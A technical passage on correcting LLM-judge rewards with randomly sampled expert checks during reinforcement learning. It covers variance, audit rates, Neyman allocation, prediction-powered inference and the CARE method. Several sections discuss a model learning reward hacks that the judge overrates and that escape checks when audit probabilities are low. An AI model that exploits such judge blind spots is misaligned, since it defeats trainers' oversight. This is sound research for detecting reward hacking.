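Guerdan and colleagues use this to estimate the average rating that a target group of people would give an AI system. Their data come from other raters, some of whom drop out, and some of the data come from other conversations. One model predicts a person's rating from the text, the rater's characteristics and a language model's guess at how such a person would rate the text. A second model estimates the weights, which account for dropouts and for the difference between the available data and the target group. They cross-fit both models.

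Valid confidence intervals don't require either model to be very accurate, but the product of the two models' errors has to shrink faster than 1/√N, where N is the number of items. At N = 10,000, 1/√N is 0.01, the product of two errors of 0.1. One model's error can be larger than 0.1 if the other's is correspondingly smaller.

The researchers tested the method on one fully synthetic dataset and on versions of PRISM and DICES with simulated dropouts. GPT-5 supplied the "human" ratings for PRISM, while people supplied those for DICES. A valid 95% interval should contain the true average in 95% of trials. Averaged across the test conditions, intervals from the best version of the method contained it in 100% of trials on the synthetic data, 93% on PRISM and 86% on DICES. The corresponding figures were 3%, 0% and 1% for PPI++, a form of prediction-powered inference that assumes that whether a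 rating is missing doesn't depend on the rater or text.

The best version learned the combined weight directly. A more traditional doubly robust version, which estimated the dropout probability and the difference between populations separately and then divided one estimate by the other, achieved only 32% on DICES. Double robustness requires only one of two models to be correct, but it helps little when neither is good enough.

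These experiments estimated average ratings and didn't train a language model. A training run would also need accurate weights for the specific kinds of output the model was starting to produce. Estimating the return rate can't help if skipping depends on something the trainer hasn't recorded. For example, if experts skip outputs because they notice a subtle fault that nothing in the data reveals, the missing verdicts will differ from the returned ones. Passing each skipped output to another expert until someone returns a verdict avoids having to estimate the return rate, but takes more expert time.

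### Outputs from an older model

The proof assumes that the current model wrote the outputs. Expert verdicts are expensive, so a trainer may want to reuse them after the model has changed. This requires a second weight:

w = π_new(y | x) / π_old(y | x)

If the new model would write an output half as often as the old model, that output counts half as much. An old output contributes w(R − b)s to the gradient, where s is computed for the new model.

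The old model must have had some chance of writing every output that the new one can write. If the new model uses a hack that the old one could never have produced, no old verdict covers it. The weights can also become extreme, because the probability of a response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens (words or pieces of words). If a response has 500 tokens and the new model makes each of them 1% more likely, the weight w is 1.01^500, or about 145.

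The trainer can avoid putting such weights on the judge's part of the update. The judge is cheap, so it can score fresh outputs from the new model, while the old verdicts supply only the correction:

(1/N) Σ gᵢ sᵢ (over new outputs) + (1/M) Σ wⱼ (Vⱼ/pⱼ)(Yⱼ − gⱼ) sⱼ (over old outputs)

N and M are the numbers of new and old outputs. If the judge is accurate, the residuals are small, and even a large w adds little noise.

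### Other methods called "doubly robust"

The method of Dudík and colleagues has almost the same structure as this last formula, but it is used for off-policy evaluation, which means using records of an old policy to estimate how well a new one would do. In the advertising example, the two protections are the model that predicts clicks and the estimate of how often the old policy showed each ad. Dudík and colleagues note that engineering constraints make perfect estimates of these probabilities rare in complex systems such as web search, so having a second protection often matters there. The method treats every recorded click as correct.

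Doubly robust policy gradients address a different problem. In *From Importance Sampling to Doubly Robust Policy Gradient*, Huang and Jiang (2020) assume that the learner sees every reward. They take a doubly robust estimate of the value of a slightly altered policy, subtract the value of the current policy and divide by the size of the change. As the change shrinks to zero, the result becomes a policy gradient.

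Their gradient estimate uses a prediction of the total future reward after each action to reduce noise, and it is unbiased even if the prediction is poor. In an environment without randomness, with exact predictions and exact gradients of those predictions, the noise disappears. But the method does not correct errors in the rewards. If a flawed judge supplies the rewards, the method still estimates the gradient of that judge's score, with less noise.

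The third method learns from people's choices between pairs of responses. Xu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Doubly Robust Alignment for Large Language Models*, estimate how often people would prefer a new model's responses to those of a reference policy, the model that wrote the responses in the dataset. A preference model predicts the choices, and the estimator adds to these predictions their errors on the recorded choices, weighted by how much more likely the new model is than the reference policy to write each response. The estimate converges to the right answer if either the preference model or the reference policy is correctly specified. The reference policy can be uncertain because the responses may have come from an outside model or from several models. Since each pair in the dataset already has a human choice, the method involves no audit probability, and it can't correct choices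 in which people preferred the worse response.

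## How much noise the judge removes

Random expert checks make the corrected reward right on average with any judge. A good judge also makes the reward less noisy, because its scores are closer to the expert's and the corrections are smaller. If the reward's variance (its average squared distance from the mean) doubles, an equally precise training update takes about twice as many outputs. Lower variance therefore saves expert time, because there are fewer outputs to check.

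### The variance from one coin toss

For a given output and verdict, the only random part of R = g + (V/p)(Y − g) is V. The ratio V/p is 1/p with probability p and 0 otherwise, so its mean is 1 and its variance is p · (1/p)² − 1, which is 1/p − 1. Multiplying a random number by a constant multiplies its variance by the square of the constant, so:

Var(R | output, Y) = (1/p − 1)(Y − g)²

Wang states this formula and proves that the reward is unbiased in the same proposition. The first factor is 19 when experts check 5% of outputs, 4 when they check 20%, and 0 when they check all of them. The second factor grows with the square of the judge's error, so overrating an output by 0.4 adds as much noise as underrating it by 0.4, and four times as much as an error of 0.2.

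Rewards also vary because some outputs are better than others. The total variance is the variance of the verdicts plus the average of the coin-toss variances:

Var(R) = Var(Y) + (1/p − 1) E[(Y − g)²]

The first term would remain even if experts scored every output. The second is the audit noise, which arises because experts check only a sample. The judge affects the audit noise only through the mean squared residual, E[(Y − g)²].

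### A judge compared with a constant

Suppose verdicts are 0 or 1, half of the outputs deserve a 1, and the judge gives each output either 0.9 or 0.1. For 90% of outputs, the judge gives the score closer to the correct verdict, so its mean squared residual is 0.9 × 0.1² + 0.1 × 0.9² = 0.09. The table compares this judge with three alternatives.

| Reward | Mean squared residual | Total variance, 5% checked | Total variance, 20% checked |
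|---|---|---|---|
| Audit-only (g = 0) | 0.50 | 9.75 | 2.25 |
| Constant 0.5 in place of a judge | 0.25 | 5.00 | 1.25 |
| Judge | 0.09 | 1.96 | 0.61 |
| Expert checks every output | – | 0.25 | 0.25 |

With 5% of outputs checked, the judge cuts the variance of the audit-only reward by a factor of five. But replacing g = 0 with the constant 0.5 achieves about 60% of that reduction without a judge. To choose the constant, the trainer only needs a rough idea of the average verdict, which earlier checks provide. The fair measure of the judge's contribution is therefore the drop in variance from 5.00 with the constant to 1.96 with the judge, a factor of about 2.6.

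Subtracting a baseline shifts the reward without changing its variance, so it does not have the same effect as using a constant for g. With the audit-only reward and a baseline of 0.5, a checked good output has an advantage of +19.5, while every unchecked output has −0.5, whatever its quality. With the constant as g and the same baseline, a checked good output has an advantage of +10, a checked bad one has −10, and an unchecked one has 0. The second scheme amounts to learning only from the checked outputs, with an ordinary baseline.

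The constant reduces variance even more for a model that usually succeeds. If 90% of outputs deserve a 1 and experts check 5% of them, the audit-only reward has a variance of 17.19, and using a constant of 0.9 lowers it to 1.80.

Experiments often omit the comparison with a constant prediction. Wang's arithmetic study compares the corrected reward with the audit-only reward, so any advantage includes whatever a constant would have contributed. An experiment by Dudík and colleagues on nine classification datasets, with 4 to 26 classes, has a similar problem. They hid the loss of every class except one chosen at random, filled in the missing losses and trained classifiers on the result. The doubly robust estimate produced much better classifiers than inverse weighting alone, which implicitly predicts a loss of 0. But with ten classes, a random guess is wrong nine times in ten, so a constant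 prediction of 1 would have been far more accurate than 0. The researchers also tested Offset Tree, an older method that they describe as using a crude reward estimate. The doubly robust classifiers were competitive with it on every dataset and significantly better on some, a smaller advantage than they had over inverse weighting.

Inconsistency in the experts' verdicts limits how much noise any judge can remove. Dudík and colleagues' variance formula has a separate term for this randomness, which a better judge can't reduce. Suppose experts would accept half of the outputs 80% of the time and the other half 20% of the time. A judge that predicted these rates exactly would still have a mean squared residual of 0.16. The total variance at 5% checking would then be 0.25 + 19 × 0.16 = 3.29, which is closer to the 5.00 for the constant than to the 0.25 for full checking.

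### The variance of the update

The policy gradient multiplies the reward by s = ∇ log π(y | x), so the coin toss adds noise in proportion to the squared length of s, written ‖s‖². For N independent outputs and a fixed baseline, the variance of the estimated gradient, summed over all weights, is:

(1/N) · { F + (1/p − 1) E[(Y − g)² ‖s‖²] }

F is the variance that one output would contribute if experts scored every output. Two judges with the same mean squared residual can produce different amounts of gradient noise, because an error adds more noise when ‖s‖² is large.

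‖s‖² tends to be large for outputs that the model rarely writes. Suppose a model chooses between two answers with probabilities of 90% and 10%, and a single weight, equal to the log-odds, controls the choice. Then s is 0.1 for the common answer and −0.9 for the rare one. The same residual produces 81 times as much noise on the rare answer, or nine times as much after weighting by how often the model gives each answer. Long answers also tend to have a large ‖s‖², because each token adds to it. A judge that is accurate on typical outputs but poor on unusual or long ones is therefore noisier in training than its average error suggests.

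A baseline computed from other corrected rewards also adds the noise from their random audits. With eight outputs per prompt and the mean of the other seven as the baseline, this increases the audit noise by roughly a seventh.

### Tuning how much the judge counts

A trainer who doubts the judge can shrink its scores. Replacing g with λg, where λ is a number fixed in advance, gives:

R = λg + (V/p)(Y − λg)

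The average is still Y for every λ, since the proof of unbiasedness holds for any score. Setting λ to 0 gives the audit-only reward, and setting it to 1 gives the ordinary corrected reward. The audit noise is lowest at λ = E[gY]/E[g²].

Adding a constant as well, so that c + λg replaces g, works better. The best c and λ are then the intercept and slope of the least-squares line that predicts verdicts from judge scores:

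λ = Cov(g, Y) / Var(g)

Cov(g, Y) is the covariance, which is positive if high scores tend to go with high verdicts. The best line's mean squared residual is (1 − ρ²)Var(Y), where ρ is the correlation between scores and verdicts. The correlation is 1 or −1 if a straight line predicts the verdicts perfectly from the scores, and 0 if the best line is flat.

The table shows what tuning does for five judges when half of the outputs are good and experts check 5% of them.

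| Judge | Variance before tuning | Best λ | Variance after tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gives 0.9 or 0.1, right nine times in ten | 1.96 | 1 | 1.96 |
| Gives 1 or 0, right nine times in ten | 2.15 | 0.8 | 1.96 |
| Gives the exact verdict plus 0.3 | 1.96 | 1 | 0.25 |
| Gives 1 or 0 at random | 9.75 | 0 | 5.00 |
| Gives 0.9 or 0.1, wrong nine times in ten | 14.12 | −1 | 1.96 |

Without tuning, a bad judge can be worse than no judge. Tuning removes the random judge's scores and leaves only the constant, and it makes the judge that is usually wrong as useful as the one that is usually right. A well-tuned judge therefore never does worse than the constant.

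The trainer has to estimate c and λ from earlier checks. A wrong value adds noise but no bias. If λ is off by 0.2 for the first judge in the table and c is adjusted to match, the variance rises from 1.96 to about 2.08. With six or seven checks per step, as in Wang's experiment, the trainer needs verdicts from many steps to get a usable estimate, and the best value may change over those steps.

The tuned coefficient comes from prediction-powered inference (PPI). Suppose there are n outputs with expert labels Y, and N more with only a judge score g. The original 2023 version of PPI then has a variance of Var(g)/N + Var(Y − g)/n. The expert labels alone give Var(Y)/n. If the judge is poor, Var(Y − g) can exceed Var(Y), and the combined estimate is then noisier than one that uses only the expert labels.

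In *PPI++*, Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic (2023) fixed this by multiplying the judge's scores by λ and estimating the best λ from the data. They report that the tuned version is essentially never worse than the original method or the expert labels alone. For PPI, the best λ is Cov(g, Y)/Var(g) divided by 1 + n/N, so it is slightly smaller when the judge has scored few extra outputs.

A single λ may be too crude if a judge is good at some tasks and bad at others. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (Sargent, Sun and colleagues, 2026) ranks language models from human comparisons, using a separate coefficient for each pair of models. It also weights each human comparison by the inverse of the probability that the platform chose that pair. It proves that, with enough data, the variance is never higher than with human labels alone. A trainer could fit one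 coefficient for code and another for essays, if there were enough checks of each.

### The most a judge can save

Suppose generating and judging outputs is free, and the trainer can afford 100 expert checks to estimate the average verdict. If the constant replaces the judge, the estimate's variance is 0.25/100 = 0.0025. With the judge from the first example and 2,000 outputs, it is 1.96/2,000 = 0.00098. If the judge scored infinitely many outputs, the variance would fall only to 0.09/100 = 0.0009. The remaining noise comes from the 100 residuals, so extra judge scores can't reduce it.

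Reaching 0.0009 with the constant would take 278 checks, so the judge makes each check worth at most 2.78. For a tuned judge, this factor depends only on the correlation:

labels needed without the judge / labels needed with it ≤ 1/(1 − ρ²)

If experts check a share p of the outputs, the exact factor is 1/(1 − (1 − p)ρ²), which is 2.55 for this judge when p is 5%. The limit means that a judge saves at most a share ρ² of the expert labels.

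| Correlation ρ | Most labels saved | One check is worth at most |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 9% | 1.1 |
| 0.5 | 25% | 1.3 |
| 0.7 | 49% | 2.0 |
| 0.8 | 64% | 2.8 |
| 0.9 | 81% | 5.3 |
| 0.95 | 90% | 10.3 |

The savings are modest until the correlation is very high. A correlation of 0.5 saves only a quarter of the labels, and saving nine out of ten requires a correlation of about 0.95.

Several studies of evaluation use the same rule. *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) uses it to plan how many labels a study needs. Gao, Sicilia and Shi (2026), in *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?*, derive a version for comparing two machine-translation systems on the same sentences. Their version uses the correlation between the difference in the two translations' automatic scores and the difference in their human ratings. They also note that a negatively correlated metric still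 reduces the number of labels needed, as in the last row of the tuning table.

Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) prove in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* that when the judge's score and the expert's verdict are both 0 or 1, no unbiased estimate has lower variance than tuned PPI. The proof assumes that experts label a uniformly random sample and that the estimate uses only scores and verdicts. Choosing which outputs to check, or using other information about them, can reduce the variance further.

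### What real judges save

Developers usually report how often a judge agrees with experts, but agreement can be high even when the correlation between their scores is low. If a model answers 90% of questions correctly, a judge that accepts every answer agrees with the experts 90% of the time. Such a judge does not reduce the number of expert labels needed, because its scores contain no information about which answers are wrong.

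Dorner and colleagues use this to derive a limit for strong models. If the judge agrees with the expert at least half the time, but no more often than the expert accepts the model's outputs, then ρ² is at most 0.5 and the judge saves at most half of the labels.

Suppose the model succeeds 90% of the time and the judge agrees with the expert 90% of the time. If the judge misses half of the wrong answers and rejects an equal number of right ones, the squared correlation between the judge's and expert's verdicts (ρ²) is about 0.2, and each check is worth 1.25 checks made without the judge. If all the judge's errors are rejections of right answers, each check is worth 1.8. On questions with two possible answers, a check is worth at most 1.125 when the model has fully overtaken its judge, meaning that it is right wherever the judge is right and on some other questions too.

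The proof assumes verdicts and scores of 0 or 1. For judges that give graded scores, the researchers prove a similar limit for tuned PPI. They measure agreement after converting each score into the actual probability that the expert accepts the output. They also show that the limit is higher for better judges, rising from two to four if the judge makes half as many mistakes as the model. A judge can therefore save many more expert checks on tasks where checking an answer is easier than producing it.

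The researchers calculated the limit from the correlations observed in their experiments. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, it stayed below two, often far below, except when leading models of 2024 judged the much weaker Llama 2 7B. On MT-Bench, which compares chatbot answers, the limit with GPT-4 as judge came close to two for some models but never reached it. Using graded scores instead of yes-or-no ones consistently helped. With Llama 3.1 405B as judge, the limit rose slightly above two for a model that was 5% less accurate than the judge.

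Dorner and colleagues also found that, in earlier studies of debiased language-model judges, the gain in effective sample size was rarely above 50% and always below 100%. The judges in all these studies are now old, but the theoretical limit depends on the judge's accuracy relative to the model's, so it still applies to newer judges when they evaluate models as strong as themselves.

Judging human preferences remains difficult for newer systems. *Do More Predictions Improve Statistical Inference?* (2026) reports that GPT-5.2 agreed with people on 68.34% of about 55,000 comparisons between language models. If the two sides win equally often and the errors are symmetric, this agreement rate corresponds to a correlation of about 0.37, which would reduce the number of labels needed by about 13%. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) recommends using a judge only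 if the squared correlation, ρ², is at least 0.4. It estimates that a judge at that threshold makes the effective sample size about 1.5 times as large. The theoretical maximum at that threshold is 1.67 times.

The gains appear much larger in *Causal Judge Evaluation* (Landesberg and Narayan, 2025), which compared five language-model systems on 4,961 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare chatbots. GPT-5 served as the expert and cost 16 times as much per response as the judge. The method fits a curve that converts judge scores, adjusted for features such as response length, into predicted GPT-5 scores, then averages the predictions for each system. With GPT-5 labels on 5% of the sample, it put 99% of pairs of systems in the right order at a fourteenth of the cost. Across all the label shares and sample sizes tested, it ordered an average of 94% of pairs correctly.

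A simple count gives almost the same cost figure. If a judge score costs 1 and a GPT-5 score costs 16, grading all five systems with GPT-5 costs 80 per prompt. Grading all five with the judge, and 5% of one system's responses with GPT-5 as well, costs 5.8, or about 14 times less. The factor of 14 therefore appears to come from a comparison with full GPT-5 grading that doesn't require equal precision. The ceiling of 1/(1 − ρ²) compares methods at equal precision, so the two results do not conflict. When GPT-5 graded 5% of the responses, about 90% of the variance in Landesberg and Narayan's estimates came from fitting the curve to so few GPT-5 labels. In the worked example at 5% checking, audit noise makes up a similar share of the total (1.71 of 1.96).

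The results on confidence intervals are a stronger argument for correction. The 95% intervals computed from raw judge scores missed the true value in all 50 repetitions. Intervals computed from calibrated scores, and corrected for uncertainty in the calibration, contained the true value about 95% of the time.

### Why training can be different

These studies measure savings on fixed systems, and the figures may not carry over to a model in training. One reason is that a judge can remove less noise as the model improves, even if the judge's accuracy stays the same. Suppose a judge that gives 1 or 0 is right about 90% of good outputs and 90% of bad ones. When the model succeeds half the time, an expert check with this judge is worth up to 2.78 checks without it. This falls to 1.64 when the model succeeds 90% of the time and to 1.07 at 99%. Once bad outputs become rare, most of the judge's rejections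 are false alarms.

A judge's correlation with the expert also depends on the mix of prompts. Suppose the model succeeds 90% of the time on easy prompts and 10% of the time on hard ones, with equal numbers of each. A judge that can tell easy prompts from hard ones, but not good answers from bad ones, could give 0.9 to every answer on an easy prompt and 0.1 to every answer on a hard one. Its mean squared residual is 0.09 and its correlation with the expert is 0.8, the same as for the judge in the first example. In an evaluation of average success, it saves just as many labels. In training, it reduces audit noise but gives no information about which answer to a prompt is better, which is what the model has to learn. The average of each prompt's earlier verdicts would work equally well. To predict the benefit for training, a developer should therefore measure the judge's correlation with the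 expert among answers to the same prompt.

Outputs in training also differ from the ones developers use to test a judge. One of the five systems in Landesberg and Narayan's study was deliberately unhelpful. The curve they had fitted on the base system worked for three others but scored the unhelpful one 0.31 too high on average, and their checks detected the error. Residuals can grow the same way as training changes the model's outputs.

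The trainer can use the existing expert checks to track how much noise the judge removes during the run. The checked outputs are a random sample, so their average squared residual estimates the audit noise, and the variance of their verdicts estimates what that noise would be if a constant replaced the judge. Weighting both by ‖s‖² gives the corresponding figures for the gradient. With 128 outputs per step and 5% of them checked, 50 steps provide about 320 verdicts, enough to show whether the judge is still clearly better than a constant. If it isn't, the trainer can lower λ or retrain the judge.

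## Which outputs to check and how often

A trainer with a fixed budget has to decide what share of the outputs to check and whether to check some with higher probability than others. Both choices affect how noisy the corrected reward is for a given budget, but they don't change its average as long as every output has a positive probability of being checked and the trainer records that probability.

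### One audit probability for every output

Suppose generating and judging an output costs c, and an expert check costs e. With audit probability p, an output costs c + pe on average, so a budget B pays for B/(c + pe) outputs. Let S be the variance of the verdicts and D the mean squared residual. Each corrected reward then has variance S − D + D/p, and the variance of the average reward is:

(1/B) · (c + pe) · (S − D + D/p)

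Raising p makes the first bracket larger, because the budget pays for fewer outputs, and the second bracket smaller. After multiplying out, only two terms depend on p: pe(S − D) and cD/p. Their product is constant, so their sum is smallest when they are equal, which gives:

p = √( cD / (e(S − D)) )

*Cost-Optimal Active AI Model Evaluation* (Angelopoulos, Eisenstein and colleagues, 2025) derives this formula for measuring a system's average rating. Earlier methods took the ratio of expensive to cheap ratings as given.

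For the judge that gives 0.9 or 0.1 and is right nine times in ten, D = 0.09 and S = 0.25. If a check costs 1 and an output costs 0.01, the best audit probability is p = √(0.0009/0.16) = 0.075. The table shows what a budget of 100 buys at several values of p.

| Audit probability | Outputs | Expected checks | Variance of the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 5,000 | 50 | 0.00183 |
| 0.0375 | 2,105 | 79 | 0.00122 |
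| 0.075 | 1,176 | 88 | 0.00116 |
| 0.15 | 625 | 94 | 0.00122 |
| 1 | 99 | 99 | 0.00253 |

Halving or doubling the checking rate p from its best value adds only 5% to the variance, so rough estimates of D and the costs are good enough for choosing p. Checking every output, however, more than doubles the variance.

The best p changes with the square root of the cost ratio. If a check costs 10,000 times as much as an output, p falls to 0.0075. A batch of 128 outputs would then contain about one check, and the trainer would multiply its residual by 133. The formula accounts only for variance, so a trainer who wants corrections in every step may prefer a higher p.

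The best p rises as D approaches S, from 0.2 when D is 0.2 to 0.49 when D is 0.24. It reaches 1 when D = eS/(e + c), which is about 0.2475 here. Above that value, the trainer should check every output, and the judge contributes nothing. A judge that always gives the average verdict as its score has D = S. Its scores give the trainer no information about unchecked outputs, so there is no reason to generate more outputs than the experts can check.

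For a tuned judge with correlation ρ, D is (1 − ρ²)S, so the best p is √( (c/e)(1 − ρ²)/ρ² ). At the same costs, the correlation of 0.37 estimated above for GPT-5.2 on human preferences gives p = 0.25.

The same derivation applies to a policy gradient if we replace S with F, the variance one fully checked output would contribute to the gradient, and D with the average of (Y − g)²‖s‖².

### Checking more where errors matter more

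A judge is usually more accurate on some outputs than on others, so the trainer can reduce noise by varying p. Let aᵢ² be the expected squared residual of output i, multiplied by ‖sᵢ‖². The output's audit noise is (1/pᵢ − 1)aᵢ², and a small increase in pᵢ reduces it at the rate aᵢ²/pᵢ². If this rate were higher for one output than for another, the trainer could lower the total noise by moving some audit probability from the second output to the first. At the best allocation the rates are equal, so pᵢ is proportional to aᵢ:

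pᵢ = k · √( E[(Y − g)² | output i] ) · ‖sᵢ‖

The trainer chooses k so that the average pᵢ matches the budget, and caps each pᵢ at 1. Statisticians call this Neyman allocation, after Jerzy Neyman, who published the rule for surveys in 1934.

Suppose the judge's typical error is 0.1 on 90% of outputs and 0.6 on the other 10%, and all outputs affect the gradient equally. With a budget for checking 5% of outputs, checking every output with equal probability gives an audit noise of 0.855. Neyman allocation checks 3.3% of the easy outputs and 20% of the hard ones, which lowers the noise to 0.405. Checking in proportion to the squared error puts too many checks on the hard outputs and brings the noise back to 0.855.

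The factor ‖s‖ makes checks more likely for outputs that have a large effect on the model's weights. In the earlier example with a common and a rare answer, ‖s‖ is nine times as large for the rare one. If the expected residuals are equal, the rare answer should be nine times as likely to be checked. Computing ‖s‖ requires a separate gradient for each output, which takes computing time but no expert time. Wang set p from the estimated residuals alone.

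The gain from checking some outputs more often than others depends on how uneven the judge's errors are. In a simulation in *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents*, equal audit probabilities gave a variance only 7.7% above that of the best possible allocation. Learning the allocation from a first wave of random checks gave a variance 7.6% above the best with 20,000 episodes, 3.8% with 100,000 and 1.8% with 500,000. Learning where to check therefore made almost no difference with 20,000 episodes.

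The same reasoning applies to budgets for generating outputs. *Adaptive Rollout Allocation for Online Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) uses predicted gradient variance to decide how many outputs to generate for each prompt. *Variance-Optimal State Resampling for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Wang, Liu and Wang, 2026) uses Neyman allocation to choose the intermediate states from which a model continues.

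### Predicting the residual

Neyman allocation depends on the size of each residual, which the trainer has to predict because the expert has not yet given a verdict. *Active Statistical Inference* (Zrnic and Candès, 2024) describes how to do this for surveys and other studies with expensive labels. Its estimator has the same form as the corrected reward, with a predictive model in place of the judge. For numerical labels, Zrnic and Candès train a second model to predict the first model's absolute error. They recommend fitting the two models to separate data, because a model's errors on its own training data are misleadingly small.

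For yes-or-no labels, the predicting model's own confidence can be used to estimate the size of the residual. If a judge's score g is the true probability that the expert will accept an output, the expected squared residual is g(1 − g). The typical residual is the square root of this, which is 0.5 for an output scored 0.5 and about 0.1 for one scored 0.99, so the second should get about a fifth as many checks. Like uncertainty routing, this works badly for hacks that the judge scores confidently. If the expert would score the second output 0, its residual is about ten times larger than predicted. Predictions based on past verdicts can find such errors once the experts have caught a few.

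Zrnic and Candès report that their method can save more than 80% of the labels that a study without a predictive model would need. That saving comes from both the predictions and the choice of which data points to label. Their theory covers estimates in a fixed population, whereas a model's outputs change during training. For regressions, they minimise the variance of one chosen coefficient, so they multiply each expected error by the data point's influence on that coefficient. In training, the multiplier is ‖s‖, which measures influence on all the weights together. *Learning U-Statistics with Active Inference* (Wang, Huo and colleagues, 2026) extends the approach to U-statistics, which average over pairs or larger groups of data points.

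### Why the probabilities need a floor

Suppose a model learns a hack that the judge scores 0.95 and the expert would score 0, and uses it in 1% of its outputs. The error model was trained without examples of this hack, so it predicts almost no residual and sets p, the probability of an expert check, to 0.001. On the other 99% of outputs, the typical residual is 0.2 and p is about 0.05.

The corrected reward is still unbiased, but a hack that the expert catches receives 0.95 − 950, or about −949. The hacks produce 92% of the audit noise, and the total is more than ten times what it would be if every output were equally likely to be checked. A run of 200 steps with 128 outputs each would contain about 256 hacks, and in three runs out of four the expert would check none of them. Those hacks would then keep the judge's score of 0.95 for the whole run, and the hack would spread. The trainer may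 not notice, because the noise estimated from checked outputs would look low when none of them is a hack.

A minimum audit probability prevents this. Zrnic and Candès mix the adaptive rule with equal probabilities:

p = (1 − τ) · p_adaptive + τ · p_equal

They set τ to 0.5 by default when they update the rule as labels arrive. If the average audit probability is 5%, every output then has at least a 2.5% chance of a check, so no residual gets a weight above 40. In the example, the experts would catch six or seven hacks over the run, and the audit noise would be about 1.1, compared with 0.92 for equal probabilities. Wang instead limited p to between 0.01 and 1, which allows weights up to 100.

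Bad error predictions can also do harm without hacking. Li, Zrnic and Candès (2025), in *Robust Sampling for Active Statistical Inference*, used post-election survey data to estimate a presidential candidate's approval rate. They trained the predictive model on a small dataset, so its uncertainty estimates were poor. Using those uncertainty estimates to choose whom to survey gave less precise results than choosing at random, because some sampling probabilities were extreme.

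Their remedy is to choose the mixture of adaptive and equal probabilities that minimises the estimated variance. A more cautious version allows for errors up to a set size in the estimated residuals and minimises the worst-case variance. With enough data and an error model that converges to the truth, the best mixture is never noisier than either rule alone. In training, the error model always lags behind the outputs, which weakens this guarantee and strengthens the case for a generous floor on the checking probabilities.

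A better judge reduces the random sampling needed, but the minimum sampling rate can't fall to zero while the judge makes mistakes. Sargent and colleagues prove a similar limit for ranking language models from human comparisons.

### Improving the judge with past verdicts

Wang's "DR-recal" rule, the grouping method mentioned earlier, uses past verdicts to improve both the judge's scores and the choice of outputs to check. It has 30 groups, one for each combination of three problem lengths and ten bands of judge score. Within each group, it averages the judge's score with earlier verdicts, giving the judge's score the weight of four verdicts. It also estimates the group's mean squared residual, starting from a cautious 0.25, and sets p in proportion to the square root of this estimate.

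For example, if the judge gives 0.8 to the answers in a group and experts have scored six of them 0, the recalibrated score is (4 × 0.8 + 6 × 0)/10 = 0.32. At p = 0.05, another answer from this group that experts would score 0 gets a reward of 0.32 if unchecked and −6.08 if checked. Without recalibration, those rewards would be 0.8 and −15.2. The average reward is 0 in both cases, but recalibration cuts the variance from auditing to less than a sixth.

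The reward stays unbiased because g and p depend only on the output and on verdicts from earlier steps. Poorly chosen groups or outdated verdicts add only noise. A new hack that is assigned to a group with a good record would start with a low audit probability, so the floor is still necessary.

Rescoring earlier outputs requires more care. *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* uses a first wave of checks to decide which outputs to check in the second. To score first-wave outputs, it fits the judge only to first-wave verdicts. Those verdicts influenced which outputs the experts checked later, so a judge fitted to the later checks could carry information about a first-wave output's own verdict.

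In Wang's training runs, the adaptive rules ended within two percentage points of the accuracy reached with equal probabilities.

### CARE: labels for the prompts that would change training most

The predicted residual estimates how wrong a score may be, but a model learns from advantages. *When Self-Belief Misleads* (Wang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) presents CARE, a method that chooses labels by how much they would change the advantages. CARE trains models on mathematics problems whose correct answers are costly to obtain. It uses a majority vote in place of a judge, giving an output 1 if it agrees with the most common answer to its prompt and 0 otherwise. Each label is the correct answer to one problem, so it can be used to score every output for that prompt.

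The researchers define the corrective advantage gap as the Euclidean distance between the advantages computed with the correct answer and those computed with the majority answer. Suppose five of eight outputs answer 12, two answer 15 and one answers 20. If 12 is correct, the gap is 0, so buying the label would not change the advantages. If 15 is correct, the gap is about 5.3. If none of the three answers is correct, all true advantages are 0 and the gap is about 2.8.

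A theorem in the paper shows that the larger the gap, the less closely the two updates can agree in direction. In the simplest case, with G outputs per prompt, the cosine of the angle between them is 1 − gap²/(2G). For the gap of 5.3, the cosine is about −0.75, so training on the majority answer would push the model largely in the wrong direction.

The true gap depends on the correct answer, so CARE has to predict it:

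1. One small classifier estimates the probability that the majority answer is correct, from signals such as the spread of answers, their lengths and the model's internal activations.
2. CARE trains on the majority answer for the prompts with the highest estimates, multiplying their advantages by that probability.
3. For the remaining prompts, a second classifier predicts the gap, and CARE buys labels for those with the largest predictions.
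4. CARE drops all other prompts from the update and retrains both classifiers on the new labels.

The table shows average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks, in per cent, for three sizes of the Qwen3 base model. The methods in the three middle rows used labels for 20% of the prompts.

| Labels | 1.7 billion weights | 4 billion | 8 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, majority answers only | 23.2 | 32.0 | 36.5 |
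| Random prompts | 22.9 | 32.2 | 35.5 |
| Prompts with the largest true gap | 22.8 | 35.0 | 39.5 |
| CARE | 25.7 | 37.1 | 43.6 |
| All prompts | 26.7 | 41.1 | 44.6 |

Labelling random prompts barely helped. That arm applied naive substitution to whole prompts and used majority answers for the unlabelled ones. CARE outperformed even a method that knew the true gaps, because that method still trained on majority answers for every unlabelled prompt. Much of CARE's advantage therefore seems to come from leaving out doubtful prompts. Its choice of which prompts to label also helped, since accuracy fell when the researchers replaced the second classifier with a random choice.

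CARE's updates are biased because it selects the highest-ranked prompts for labeling instead of drawing them at random. Every prompt's audit probability is therefore effectively 0 or 1, and there are no inverse-probability weights. If the first classifier classifies a wrong majority answer as reliable, CARE trains on that answer with no chance of a check. Dropping prompts also shifts training toward the kinds of problem that remain.

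The predicted gap could still guide unbiased checks. A trainer could check each prompt with probability p, proportional to its predicted gap but with a set minimum, and use the corrected advantages Ã + (V/p)(A − Ã). Here Ã comes from the majority answer, A comes from the correct one, and V is 1 if the prompt is checked and 0 otherwise. The corrected advantages equal A on average. Because the gap is the length of A − Ã, this would be Neyman allocation applied to whole prompts, apart from differences in how strongly the outputs affect the gradient. The CARE experiments did not test this weighted correction, so they don't show whether removing the bias would be worth the extra noise.

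## What happens when the judge is systematically wrong

A judge's average score over a model's outputs is the average expert verdict plus the average amount by which the judge overrates. The update from judge-only training splits the same way:

∇E[g] = ∇E[Y] + ∇E[g − Y]

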